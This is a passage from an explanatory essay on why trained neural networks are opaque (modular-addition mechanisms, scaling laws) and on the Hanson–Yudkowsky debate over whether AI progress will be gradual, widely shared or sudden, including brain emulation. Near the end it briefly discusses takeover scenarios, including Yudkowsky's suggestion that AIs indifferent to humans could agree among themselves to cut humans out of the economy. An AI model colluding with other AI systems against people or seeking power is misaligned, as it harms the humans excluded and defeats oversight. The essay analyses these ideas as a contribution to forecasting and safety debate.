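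If a network has a single weight, anyone can read off what it has learned. This is harder with two weights in a row. If the output is w₂ × w₁ × the input and the task is to multiply the input by 3, any pair of weights whose product is 3 will do. Simon and colleagues describe a law for simple networks like this one, which says that w₁² − w₂² stays constant throughout training when the steps are very small. A network that starts with weights of 1 and 1 therefore ends with about 1.73 and 1.73, while one that starts with 2 and 0.5 ends with about 2.33 and 1.29. The two networks give the same outputs as each other both before and after training, but their weights differ. A weight of 2.33 therefore depends on the starting point as well as the task, and it can't be interpreted without the other weight.

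The loss also depends only on the network's outputs, so training does not favour internal steps that people can follow. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an essay in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), notes that the machinery behind a single behaviour of a language model could be in a thousand different places. The essay contrasts this with Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. People wrote Deep Blue's code by hand, so they can look at any part of it and see what it contributes.

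Knowing a network's architecture and learning rule is not enough to predict what it will learn. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a researcher's blog post, recounts a 2016 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary image-recognition networks on photographs with random labels. No pattern linked the photographs to their labels, but the networks memorised the labels anyway. One network matched the random labels for 95.2 per cent of its training images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With true labels, the same kinds of network, trained the same way, learn to classify new photographs. Any explanation of their success must therefore take the data into account.

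### Addition modulo 113

For a few small networks, researchers have worked out in detail what training produced. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed a network that had learned addition modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours. You subtract 113 from any sum that reaches 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

The network was a transformer with one layer and a little over 200,000 weights. It received each number from 0 to 112 as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, together with the correct answers, and tested it on the rest.

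A programmer could write this calculation in one line, but the network arrived at a much more roundabout method. It first turns each number into an angle, like the position of a pointer on a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks. The network uses several frequencies. For a frequency k, each increase of one in the first number, a, turns the pointer by k marks, so the angle is wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network represents this angle by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for the second number, b.

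The middle of the network then combines the two angles, using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The pointer is now at the angle for a + b. A full turn brings it back to where it began, which has the same effect as subtracting 113.

Finally, the network scores every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

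A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which here happens only for the right answer. With a single frequency, though, some wrong answers would score almost as high. For 100 + 50, where the right answer is 37, the answer 45 scores 0.998 when k is 14, because it is wrong by 8 and 8 × 14 is 112, one mark short of a full turn. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores only about 1.4.

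Nanda and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the network. They replaced the outputs of 433 of the 512 units in its middle layer with formulas made of sines and cosines, and its accuracy did not change. When they removed the five frequencies from its final scores, its performance fell to chance. When they removed everything except those frequencies, the loss fell by 70 per cent. This is strong evidence, since removing everything else should have made the network worse if the account had missed an important part of the mechanism.

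They could also follow the mechanism as it developed. The training included weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero throughout training. During the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training pairs and did badly on the others. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the trigonometric mechanism formed alongside the memorised answers, but the test results hardly changed. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, which required larger weights than the mechanism did, and accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late jump "grokking". It looks sudden in the test results, although the mechanism had been forming for thousands of passes.

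This explanation took a lot of manual work, even for a very simple task, and it didn't let the researchers predict when such a jump would come. It also doesn't cover every network that learns to add. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which different hyperparameters led to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

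Researchers had more trouble with multiplication. When they looked for frequencies in networks that had learned to multiply modulo a prime number, they found a dense jumble, which suggested a less intelligible method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they had used the wrong mathematical tool. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3: 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7, just as 12 is. If researchers label each number by its exponent, they find only a few clear frequencies, which show that the network multiplies by adding exponents. A mechanism can thus look messy until somebody finds the right way to describe it. This result does not show how far such work extends to large models.

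### What a scaling law predicts

Developers can't work out the mechanism of a large language model in advance, but they can forecast its average error before they train it. Simon and colleagues describe how, within one family of architectures, the final loss follows a simple curve that depends on the size of the network, the amount of data and the compute. A common way to write such a scaling law is:

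L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss on text that the network did not see in training. N is the number of weights, and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from the network being finite, and the third is from the data being finite. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to measurements. Compute does not appear separately because it is roughly proportional to N × D.

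Suppose α is 0.3. Making the network ten times larger then halves the second term, and another tenfold increase halves it again. The third term stays the same unless the builders also add data, so they normally increase network size and data together. They can fit the constants on small, cheap networks and extend the curve to a far more expensive one. That gives them a reason to expect a return on their money without any theory of how the finished network will work.

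The forecast is of the average loss over an enormous variety of text, and an average can hide almost any particular ability. For example, suppose one word in every 10,000 is the answer to a multiplication problem. If a small network gives the right answer a probability of one in a thousand and a larger one gives it a probability close to 1, the loss on those words falls by 6.9, but the average loss falls by only about 0.0007. The larger network has learned to multiply, but slightly better guesses about punctuation could have produced the same drop.

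Nanda and colleagues cite research on large language models in which the average loss fell smoothly as the models grew, while scores on many tests jumped. Some of these jumps may come from how the tests are scored. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, warns that real transitions are easy to confuse with such effects and that scaling relations do not replace an understanding of mechanisms. The smooth fall in loss also lacks an explanation. According to Simon and colleagues, nobody can reliably calculate the exponents of this curve in advance from the data and the architecture, so developers have to measure them.

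### Whether a theory is coming

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, complained about this lack of theory in a talk at the field's main conference. "Machine learning has become alchemy," he said (Synced, 2017). Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the comparison was insulting and wrong, because engineers have almost always built things before anyone understood them in theory. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), a follow-up from Rahimi's side, explains that "alchemy" referred to a method that gets practical results and was not meant as an insult. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi asked for simple experiments and theorems that would make the field's practical knowledge easier to teach.

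Theorists at the time tried to guarantee a network's performance on new data by measuring how many different patterns that type of network could fit. By such measures, even a network with 100,000 weights should have been useless outside its training data. The random-label experiment showed that practical networks could fit almost anything, so their success with true labels needed another explanation.

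More recent theorists mostly try to predict what happens in a typical training run and check their predictions by experiment. One of their best results concerns the step size, η. Curvature measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. In the one-weight example above, it is 8. Gradient descent settles only if the curvature is below 2/η, so any step size above 0.25 would make w overshoot further each time. Simon and colleagues report that when researchers train a typical large network on all its data at every step, the curvature climbs to about 2/η and then stays near it. Theorists can explain in some detail why it stops there, but they do not yet have a good account of why it rises.

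Theory has also helped developers choose hyperparameters. The best step size normally changes with a network's width, so developers would have to search for it again at full scale. Theorists worked out how to adjust the settings so that a step size tuned on a narrow network remains close to the best one for a wide network.

Simon and colleagues take such results as signs that a general theory is emerging, and they expect it to answer ten major open questions within a decade. They also point to regularities across very different systems. For example, image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random input. If different networks tend to learn the same solutions, a fairly simple explanation may cover all of them. But Simon and colleagues acknowledge that some of the apparent similarity depends on how researchers measure it.

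*Position* (2025) argues that deep networks can handle complicated tasks because many such tasks break down into small steps that each depend on only a few inputs. This would explain why a suitable set of weights exists, but the paper concedes that theorists understand much less about how training finds it.

The blogger who described the random-label experiment was sceptical of Simon and colleagues' programme in *Quick paper review*. He thought the theory had mainly explained known facts and that engineers who train language models had found little use for it. He also objected that it offers "no hope" of understanding the algorithms inside any particular network. He partly changed his mind in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, after reading more about mean-field theory, which studies extremely wide networks by tracking the overall distribution of their units.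 He found a longer record of cumulative progress than he had expected. The method for transferring step sizes grew out of this work. He still thought that a theory explaining which features a network learns was far from established.

Mean-field theory might eventually help explain mechanisms too. *Mean field sequence*, an introduction to the subject, says that theorists could have derived the trigonometric method for modular addition from a model of an infinitely wide network, even if Nanda had never found it by hand. If that approach worked for harder tasks, builders could learn something about a mechanism before they trained the network. Language is far less orderly than modular addition, though, and some commenters on these posts argued that the missing piece is a theory of data.

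*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* expresses the hope that people can discover general principles of intelligence. Human brains evolved to make hand axes but can also design nuclear reactors, which suggests that such principles exist. The essay compares intelligence to fire, which chemists understand even though nobody can predict which splinter of a log will become the first ember to float away. Scientists might likewise come to understand intelligence in general, even if the details of a particular language model remain too messy to explain.

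### The predictions of 2008

Yudkowsky drew his own comparison with alchemy nine years before Rahimi did. In "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", a post in Hanson and Yudkowsky's collection, he describes meeting a man who admired neural networks because they solve problems without anybody knowing how. Yudkowsky answered that a person's ignorance is a fact about that person and cannot be what makes the network work.

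He then listed five ways in which people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence: buying a computer as fast as a brain and running the best available neural network algorithms on it, waiting for the internet to become complex enough to think, typing in a vast number of common-sense facts, copying a human brain part by part, and simulating evolution. He did not say that large neural networks would work, but he granted that the last two methods would eventually, though simulating evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon.

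The proposal about neural networks came closest to what happened. Among other things, it lacked the enormous collections of text and the architectures that people had yet to invent, so Yudkowsky was right that raw computing speed would not be enough. But the missing ingredients did not include a theory of intelligence. He accepted that evolution could produce a mind, which should perhaps have made him more open to this possibility, because evolution, like gradient descent, is a blind search that keeps whatever works. Gradient descent is much more efficient, because it calculates a useful direction for every weight at once instead of relying on chance mutations.

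Yudkowsky also argued that people who lack insight have no good grounds for hope, just as an alchemist had no reason to expect gold from a particular formula. This was a fair criticism of many AI projects before 2008. Scaling laws later gave developers grounds he had not considered, since a measured curve can justify a forecast even if nobody can explain it. But these forecasts cover only the average loss, and he was right that builders who succeeded in this way would not know how their systems worked. Training works well because it can search among solutions that nobody knows how to write down, and the builders' lack of understanding is a consequence of searching there.

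Hanson made his prediction a day earlier, in a post called "Shared AI Wins". He wrote that it was "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, because such a machine would have far too little content. He had more hope for Cyc, a long-running project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge into a database by hand. Yudkowsky asked in the comments if human babies didn't learn from raw data. Hanson replied that babies inherit a lot of guidance about which patterns to look for, and that parents direct their attention to useful ones. He added that an AI would have to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage".

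Hanson's forecast about method has aged badly. Today's most capable systems began as general-purpose architectures trained on huge amounts of text, and nobody had to organise that text into a database of facts, though he thought somebody would have to. Yudkowsky was closer, since he pictured an AI that would start with even less built-in knowledge than a baby and learn most of what it needed. But Hanson was right that content is important. A network trained on books, conversations and computer code learns what people have already worked out, in words they chose for teaching and persuading one another. Such text is raw only in the sense that nobody has arranged it for a machine. Even in that sense the data is not entirely raw, because the later stages of training add more human guidance.

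Hanson's preferred route would also produce a mind full of human content, copied directly from one person's brain. The table compares the two kinds of machine.

| | Em | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Component understanding | Essential and still incomplete; builders need good models of neurons and of how synapses change | Complete from the start, because people design the units |
| Recipe understanding | An outline only: scan, model and run; nobody knows how much detail the copy needs | A working procedure, found largely by trial and error; scaling laws forecast average loss |
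| Mechanism understanding | Unnecessary if Hanson's porting argument holds, though Byrnes doubts that builders could do without it | Unnecessary for training; researchers have worked it out afterwards for small cases such as modular addition |
| Where the abilities come from | Evolution and the experience of the person scanned | Gradient descent on data that is largely the work of many people |

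## The case that opaque systems improve gradually and in many places at once

Hanson's forecast that progress will be gradual and widely shared starts from the builders' ignorance. It needs four premises:

1. A capable mind depends on a vast amount of detail.
2. Its builders therefore improve it mostly through many small changes, and seldom through one large insight.
3. Those changes leak from one developer to another.
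4. Nobody can redesign a system wholesale without understanding it, and this applies to the system itself as well as to its builders.

Without the leaks, progress could still be gradual, but it might all happen inside one project.

### A lead of about a year

In "Emulations Go Foom", a post in Hanson and Yudkowsky's collection, Hanson imagined how companies might race to build the first brain emulation. At first, an attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success might cost a trillion dollars. The attempt could still be worthwhile for society, but no investor with a trillion dollars would believe it. Once such an attempt costs less than a billion, dozens of groups try. Most fail within ten years, and others learn from their failures what to avoid.

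In Hanson's scenario, one group eventually makes an em that is clearly sane and cooperative, and investors respond by putting enormous sums into its rivals. A rival using a very different method would have to retool before it could copy the successful one, but Hanson could not think of many such methods. He concluded that the leader could hardly be much more than a year ahead.

The first em would probably cost too much to be useful. Its makers would look for ways to run it more cheaply, checking each time that it had stayed sane. Hanson expected them to cut the cost by several orders of magnitude quite easily, then progress slowly through many small improvements. Some group would start selling ems once they cost well below the wages of some profession, even though selling them might expose its methods. Customers and regulators might need months or years to accept the new workers, and by then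 the first group to make an em might no longer be in the lead. Hanson thought that the winner could earn trillions of dollars and that its country might dominate the world as Britain once did, but that nobody would get far enough ahead to take over.

Hanson's main historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help improve one another. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext and videoconferencing. Engelbart understood where computing was going long before most people did, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate among a large community of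 builders and users. Yudkowsky thought instead that Engelbart's team failed because what it produced did too little to make the team better at producing more.

### Insight and detail

Yudkowsky argued that the lack of a simple theory of intelligence does not show that intelligence must be a mass of detail. In "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence" he wrote that people who do not know how intelligence works tend to see it as inherently chaotic, mistaking their own ignorance for knowledge that the problem is intractable. Stars, chemistry and life also looked mysterious until scientists found the theories behind them.

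Yudkowsky was right about this, but Hanson had another reason for his view. He replied that anyone who counts on powerful insights has to ask how often they come and how many are needed, and he found AI's record discouraging. Yudkowsky answered that whether such insights exist and whether a group will find them in a reasonable time are separate questions. This distinction also helps Hanson, because his forecast could be right even if there is a compact theory, as long as no project finds enough of it quickly enough to leave everyone else behind.

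In "Wrapping Up" Hanson set the threshold for this so high that even twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would fall far short of it. He did not explain how he chose this threshold. He also asked what evidence there was for so many insights in close succession, since he had mostly seen variations on a few old ideas in the AI research he had read.

In October 2017 Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, as some evidence for his position. Earlier versions first studied human games. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and played against itself, and after three days it won all 100 games against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky pointed out that DeepMind had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and ended up with a stronger player. Hanson replied that computer scientists have long had simple, general tools that beat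 people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that these had not added up to general intelligence.

Go suited Yudkowsky's argument unusually well. A program can generate as many practice games as needed, and the rules determine who won each one. Nobody has a comparable way to score everything a person might say or do, which is one reason developers of language models have relied heavily on human text.

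### Making an em cheaper

Yudkowsky found it much harder to believe that a company could make ems vastly cheaper without understanding them than that it could make ems at all. He compared this to copying a whole bird and then making the copy several orders of magnitude more efficient without knowing how it works. He wrote that any technology that could make an em a thousand times cheaper without driving it insane would be "powerful enough to upgrade the uploads".

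This is a dilemma for Hanson. If the builders understand ems well enough to make such savings, they should also be able to make ems smarter, and Hanson's economy of roughly human workers will not last long. If they don't understand ems that well, ems can get cheaper only as fast as computers do.

Hanson answered that the computation could be reduced because the first em would be much too detailed. Builders who don't know which details matter will include as many as their computers can handle. Later they can remove details and check whether the em still behaves normally, without having to learn anything about how it thinks. If the simplest of the neuron models described earlier turned out to be good enough everywhere, switching to it from one that tracks the flow of ions would cut the arithmetic by a factor of at least 25 and perhaps more than 250.

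To reach a factor of a thousand they would need other savings too, and each would need testing. Some faults appear quickly, but a slightly wrong learning rule might take months to show. Removing useless detail also makes the em more useful, because its owner can then run it faster or make more copies. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, thought that could be enough to set off an explosive rise.

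Since 2012, developers of language models have cut the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance by a factor of thousands, without working out how the trained models produce their answers. Yudkowsky was therefore wrong if he meant that large efficiency gains always require that kind of understanding. But he was right to connect efficiency gains with better models, because a developer who can match last year's model with half the compute can also use the full amount to train a better one.

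These developers mostly improved the training recipe and trained new networks from scratch. The builders of an em could not do that, because no recipe would reproduce a particular person's memories and skills, so they would have to alter the em they had. Hanson's doubt about wholesale redesign therefore applies to ems more than to trained networks. He compared minds to cities, but developers can replace a whole network with one of a different design, even if they understand the new one no better than the old.

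### Where the gains in language models came from

Researchers compare training methods by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half as much compute as the old one.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used a dataset of 230 language models to estimate that better methods had multiplied efficiency by a factor of roughly 20,000 in about a decade. It attributed a factor of about 7 to the transformer architecture, introduced in 2017. Because gains of this kind multiply, researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale, where a factor of 7 is only about a fifth of the total. Progress also did not clearly slow after 2017. These findings suggested a steady stream of smaller improvements, as Hanson had expected.

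Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by swapping the modern components of a small transformer, one at a time, for older ones. They measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss. Most swaps raised the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying the separate gains, including the one from the transformer itself, gives a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9.

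The transformer looked far more important when they compared networks of different sizes. It had replaced the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time. Suppose that, above the loss nobody can avoid, the LSTM's loss falls with compute as C^(−α) and the transformer's as C^(−α′). The gain from switching is then:

f(C) = k C^(1 − α/α′)

Here k is a constant. The gain is the same at every scale if the two exponents are equal, and it grows with compute if α′ is larger. For example, if α is 0.08 and α′ is 0.10, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.6.

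Gundlach and colleagues found that the exponents did differ. The transformer's advantage grew from a factor of 7.9 at a fairly high loss to 29 at a lower one, and extending their curves to the compute budgets of 2023 implies a factor of 352. They estimated that a better rule for dividing compute between network size and the amount of text contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else they considered a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give about 3,360, and the transformer and the new rule account for 88 per cent of that on a logarithmic scale.

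In Hanson's terms, 3,360 is nearly twelve doublings, and more than eight of them came from a single change of architecture. The comparison is loose, because halving the compute needed to train a system does not double what it can do. Still, the result counts against his view that architecture has only a minor influence. It fits better with his doubts about a dense sequence of insights, since Gundlach and colleagues describe rare architectural changes separated by long periods of refinement. The transformer's inventors worked at Google, but they published it, so Google could not keep the advantage to itself.

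These results also show how a single insight can look like steady progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63 per cent a year when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against a plain transformer. The apparent growth comes from applying more compute to a method whose advantage increases with scale, without any new discovery. Progress can thus be gradual even when Hanson's reason for expecting it, the accumulation of many small improvements, is mostly wrong.

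The exact figures are uncertain. The estimate for 2023 extends the curves far beyond the largest network in the experiments, which had 29 million weights. An earlier abstract by Gundlach and colleagues put the total at 6,930, about twice the revised figure, although the share from changes that depend on scale was still close to 90 per cent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the share may be even higher. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant factor of 2 for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some parts of the network for each word. Forethought cites other studies that put its advantage at 7 or 20 and found that it grows with compute.

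A later experiment further supported the idea that detail matters. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained networks on every combination, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest budget they tried, better data was worth a factor of 12 and better recipes a factor of 3.7. The early text came from web pages recommended by Reddit users, while the latest came from a far larger part of the web, filtered by a program that predicts which pages will improve a model.

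Collecting and cleaning text is close to what Hanson meant by gathering content. But the comparison begins two years after the transformer appeared, so it leaves out the largest architectural gain. Patel and Han also warn that careful filtering may matter less for large networks, which can learn from a lot of mediocre text. They think better recipes mattered mainly because they let developers train much larger networks without training breaking down, and an experiment with small networks cannot measure that.

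Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) uses both kinds of evidence to suggest that most of the apparent progress in algorithms may come from better data, and that much of the measured gain may come from a handful of changes that work better at larger scale. The blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that improvements in the core learning algorithm amount to the transformer plus perhaps another factor of 10 since 2018.

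All these studies concern the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Patel and Han write that many of the gains of the past two years came instead from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Forethought thinks that one form, in which models reason at length about problems with checkable answers, probably produced the largest single leap in recent years. Nobody has yet worked out how much of that leap came from large improvements and how much from small ones.

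### How quickly methods leak

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether AI systems could share what they had learned. Yudkowsky thought this would be difficult, because two AIs with different architectures would store even the concept of an apple in incompatible forms. Hanson expected developers to settle on common standards, as the makers of other technologies had done after an early period of great variety.

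Developers did converge on the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Yudkowsky was still partly right, because a developer cannot simply copy one model's knowledge of apples from its weights into another model's. But any model can learn from text, whatever its internal form, so developers can train on the same public collections and on text written by other models.

The best evidence on leakage comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests into one score and measures how long ago the best closed models reached the level of today's best open ones. From January to May 2026 the average lag was four months, compared with the three months it had found for 2023 to 2025. The method favours open models when scores are close, and under a stricter rule the lag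 was six months.

One pair of models shows that a follower can catch up using much less compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Less than six months later, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148, a difference within the margin of error. By Epoch AI's estimates, which are speculative for GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 took about a tenth as much compute to train.

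Other measurements vary with the tests and the date. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leaders in April 2026. *How far behind are open models* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the longer figure is probably more accurate. In cybersecurity, the UK's AI safety institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found much the same. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest and shortest figure, with the best open-weight model 93 days behind on 3 December and the best American one 177 days behind.

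All of these lags are shorter than the year Hanson allowed, though he was writing about ems. However, they are measured only against models that companies have released or let others test, and Epoch AI notes that the leading laboratories sometimes hold back their best. The lags also don't show how the followers caught up. Some methods leak through published papers and staff who change jobs, but rivals may also discover them independently. Forethought argues that growing compute makes independent discovery easier. By now even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100, so any developer with enough compute who tried one would notice the advantage.

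Shulman doubted that a determined project would leak so much. He wrote that companies often keep technical secrets for months, and that armies keep them for years when the people involved believe in the cause. The Manhattan Project lost secrets to the Soviet Union partly because many nuclear scientists sympathised with communism, but it guarded them better against the Nazis. A project with ems could staff its laboratory with copies of a few people it trusted. Hanson replied that companies seeking profit would choose people for their skills rather than their loyalty, and that even twins fight. But an em kept on its owner's private computer could not carry secrets to a new job at a rival. A company that used its own language models for most of its research would have the same advantage.

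A lead measured in months also matters more when progress is faster. Hanson guessed that an economy of ems would double every week to month. At one doubling a month, a year's lead would amount to twelve doublings, or a factor of about 4,000. He had estimated the lead for when the first em appeared, before growth accelerated. For progress to stay widely shared after that, methods would have to leak much faster than they do now.

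### Gradual progress in few hands

In "Friendliness Factors", Hanson himself listed many reasons, besides large insights and a lack of leaks, why one competitor might pull ahead of the others. They include unequal resources, early wins that make later ones easier, and resources that the first comer can seize and defend. Leaks, shared standards and dependence on the same suppliers keep competitors closer together. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list, but gave most weight to how fast a competitor's output could improve the competitor itself. On this account, one developer can pull ahead by making far more improvements than the others, even if each one is small.

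Compute is the obvious example. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer whose compute stayed the same for five years would end up with about a thousandth of the leaders' compute. It would also gain less from new methods, because the most important ones work best at large scale. For a developer limited to 10¹⁶ operations, which is tiny by current standards, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the gain from a decade of better hardware. Small developers may also fail to recognise an important method, because it can look unremarkable until somebody tries it at scale.

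Smooth scaling curves make progress look gradual, but they can also concentrate it in the companies that can raise the most money, because they give those companies good reason to spend that money.

So far this has left several companies near the front. In Epoch AI's data for the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155, with a wide margin of error on each. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was the strongest open-weight model, at 152. Hanson has so far been right to doubt that one project would leave all the others far behind. But this group is much smaller than the large community of developers he pictured, and it could shrink further if competing becomes more expensive, even without a sudden jump in what the systems can do.

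Yudkowsky raised a different objection to Hanson's argument in the comments on "Wrapping Up". He wrote that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not leave one another behind than to argue that together they will not leave humans behind. If the AIs did not value humans, they could agree among themselves to cut humans out of the economy. Hanson answered that the AIs would rely on institutions such as property rights to keep the peace with one another, and would find it hard to exterminate humans without endangering those institutions.

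## How opaque systems can still change suddenly

Abrupt change can happen without a redesign or a theory of intelligence. A copy of a brain might fail for years and then start to work. A company might find that it can run a million skilled researchers at once, or an automatic search might become much faster. Hanson's case for gradual progress does not cover these changes, because it depends on the difficulty of redesigning a mind that nobody understands.

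### An em that almost works

Hanson accepted that an emulation could arrive abruptly. He and Yudkowsky debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011, and their collection includes the transcript. An audience member asked whether a machine able to take over the world would emerge in one place or more broadly. Hanson admitted that emulation fitted Yudkowsky's concerns much better than the other scenarios did. He said an emulation is useless until it is right, at which point it works as well as the person it copies and its owner can make many more. He compared this to a signal from aliens, which sounds like noise until somebody cracks the code and then yields one technical secret after another. Yudkowsky made a similar point about partial success, saying that dialling 90 per cent of his phone number correctly does not get you 90 per cent of him.

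Hanson argued in 1994 that brain states are stable against small disturbances. This stability helps to explain how a brain simulation could have a sharp threshold between failing and working. Suppose each step of the simulation multiplies any existing error in the brain's state by a factor r. If r is 0.99, an error shrinks to almost nothing within a thousand steps. If r is 1.01, it grows about 21,000-fold. Slightly better models of the neurons could move r from above 1 to below it, and so change the simulation's output from noise to a working mind. A real brain would have many kinds of error, some more serious than others, which would probably blur the threshold.

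Technology usually improves gradually, but commenters in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of a 2014 online series on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, discussed why brain emulation might be different. One suggested that the builders of an emulation would in effect steal a finished technology instead of designing one. If an advanced civilisation had locked up its machines nearby, people could get better at picking locks for decades and gain nothing until a lock opened. Others offered nuclear bombs and broken ciphers as examples of sudden jumps. The designer of a cipher called Nimbus believed that breaking it would require trying all 2¹²⁸ keys, but within a year somebody broke it in about a thousand steps. Those jumps came from understanding physics or mathematics, whereas the lock-pickers would not need to understand the machines they were trying to reach.

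People who doubt sudden jumps often argue that a poor version of a technology comes before a good one. Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology*, a short note on the 2011 exchange, raises the question of whether this would apply to emulation. To some extent it would. Schons expects a working fly and a working mouse to come before a human, and he expects the first human emulations to lack any particular person's memories. People would learn from these early emulations that ems were coming, but the emulations would earn very little, so economic value would still jump even if no one was surprised. One commenter in the reading group pointed out that people can learn useful principles from brains without copying them in detail. Some of the value might therefore arrive early.

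### Which technology arrives last

Bostrom pointed out that the order in which the scan, the cell models and the hardware become available affects how much warning people get. It also affects how many ems the first successful project can run.

If hardware comes last, the first em appears as soon as some project can afford to run a single one. James Miller, an economist who wrote a guest post for the 2008 debate, thought this could happen while ems were still very expensive. A group with $300 million could rent roughly $3 billion worth of computers for a thousand hours at off-peak times. Its em might think at a tenth of human speed. Nobody would hire such an em, but everybody would then expect cheap ones within their lifetimes. Miller suspected that governments would spend trillions racing to build them, though Hanson saw no need for a race. In this case the jump in ability is small, and people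 have years to prepare.

The first success is much bigger if hardware is already cheap. Suppose a project could afford the hardware for one em this year, but a scan or a good model takes another 20 years. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same money will by then buy hardware for about a thousand ems.

Hanson thought brain emulation would be more dangerous if the last missing piece was a good model of brain cells rather than a scanner. People can watch the cost of a scan fall, and he expected a big consortium to form and pay for one when it became cheap enough. Nobody can say in advance when the cell models will be good enough, so one laboratory might succeed alone when everything else needed for emulation is already available.

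In 2011 Hanson considered it relatively unlikely that computing would be cheap by the time the other technologies were ready. Later evidence is less reassuring. By Schons's estimates, existing hardware could already run a human-scale model made of the simplest neurons, but even his optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s. If prices fall as fast as in the example, they would halve about ten times by then. But the cells may need models that track the flow of ions. Each em would then take 25 to 250 times as much arithmetic, and the number of ems in the example would fall from a thousand to between 4 and 40.

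### A million researchers

A project with many ems could have them work on improving ems. Carl Shulman modelled this in his 2008 guest post *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*. His model starts when running an em engineer becomes cheaper than hiring a human one. From then on, the project needs more hardware, rather than more human experts, to grow.

The model has three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving the design of ems. The hardware base, h, is the amount of computing hardware the project has, which Shulman treated as fixed in the short run. Efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. It depends on s, because research makes ems cheaper to run. The stock of knowledge then grows at the rate:

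ds/dt = h × e(s)

The right-hand side is simply the number of researchers at work, since each of them adds one researcher-year per year.

Shulman gave no numerical example, but one shows how much depends on the hardware. Suppose e is proportional to s, so that twice as much knowledge lets the same hardware run twice as many researchers. Growth is then exponential, and s doubles every T years, where:

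T = ln 2 × s / (h × e)

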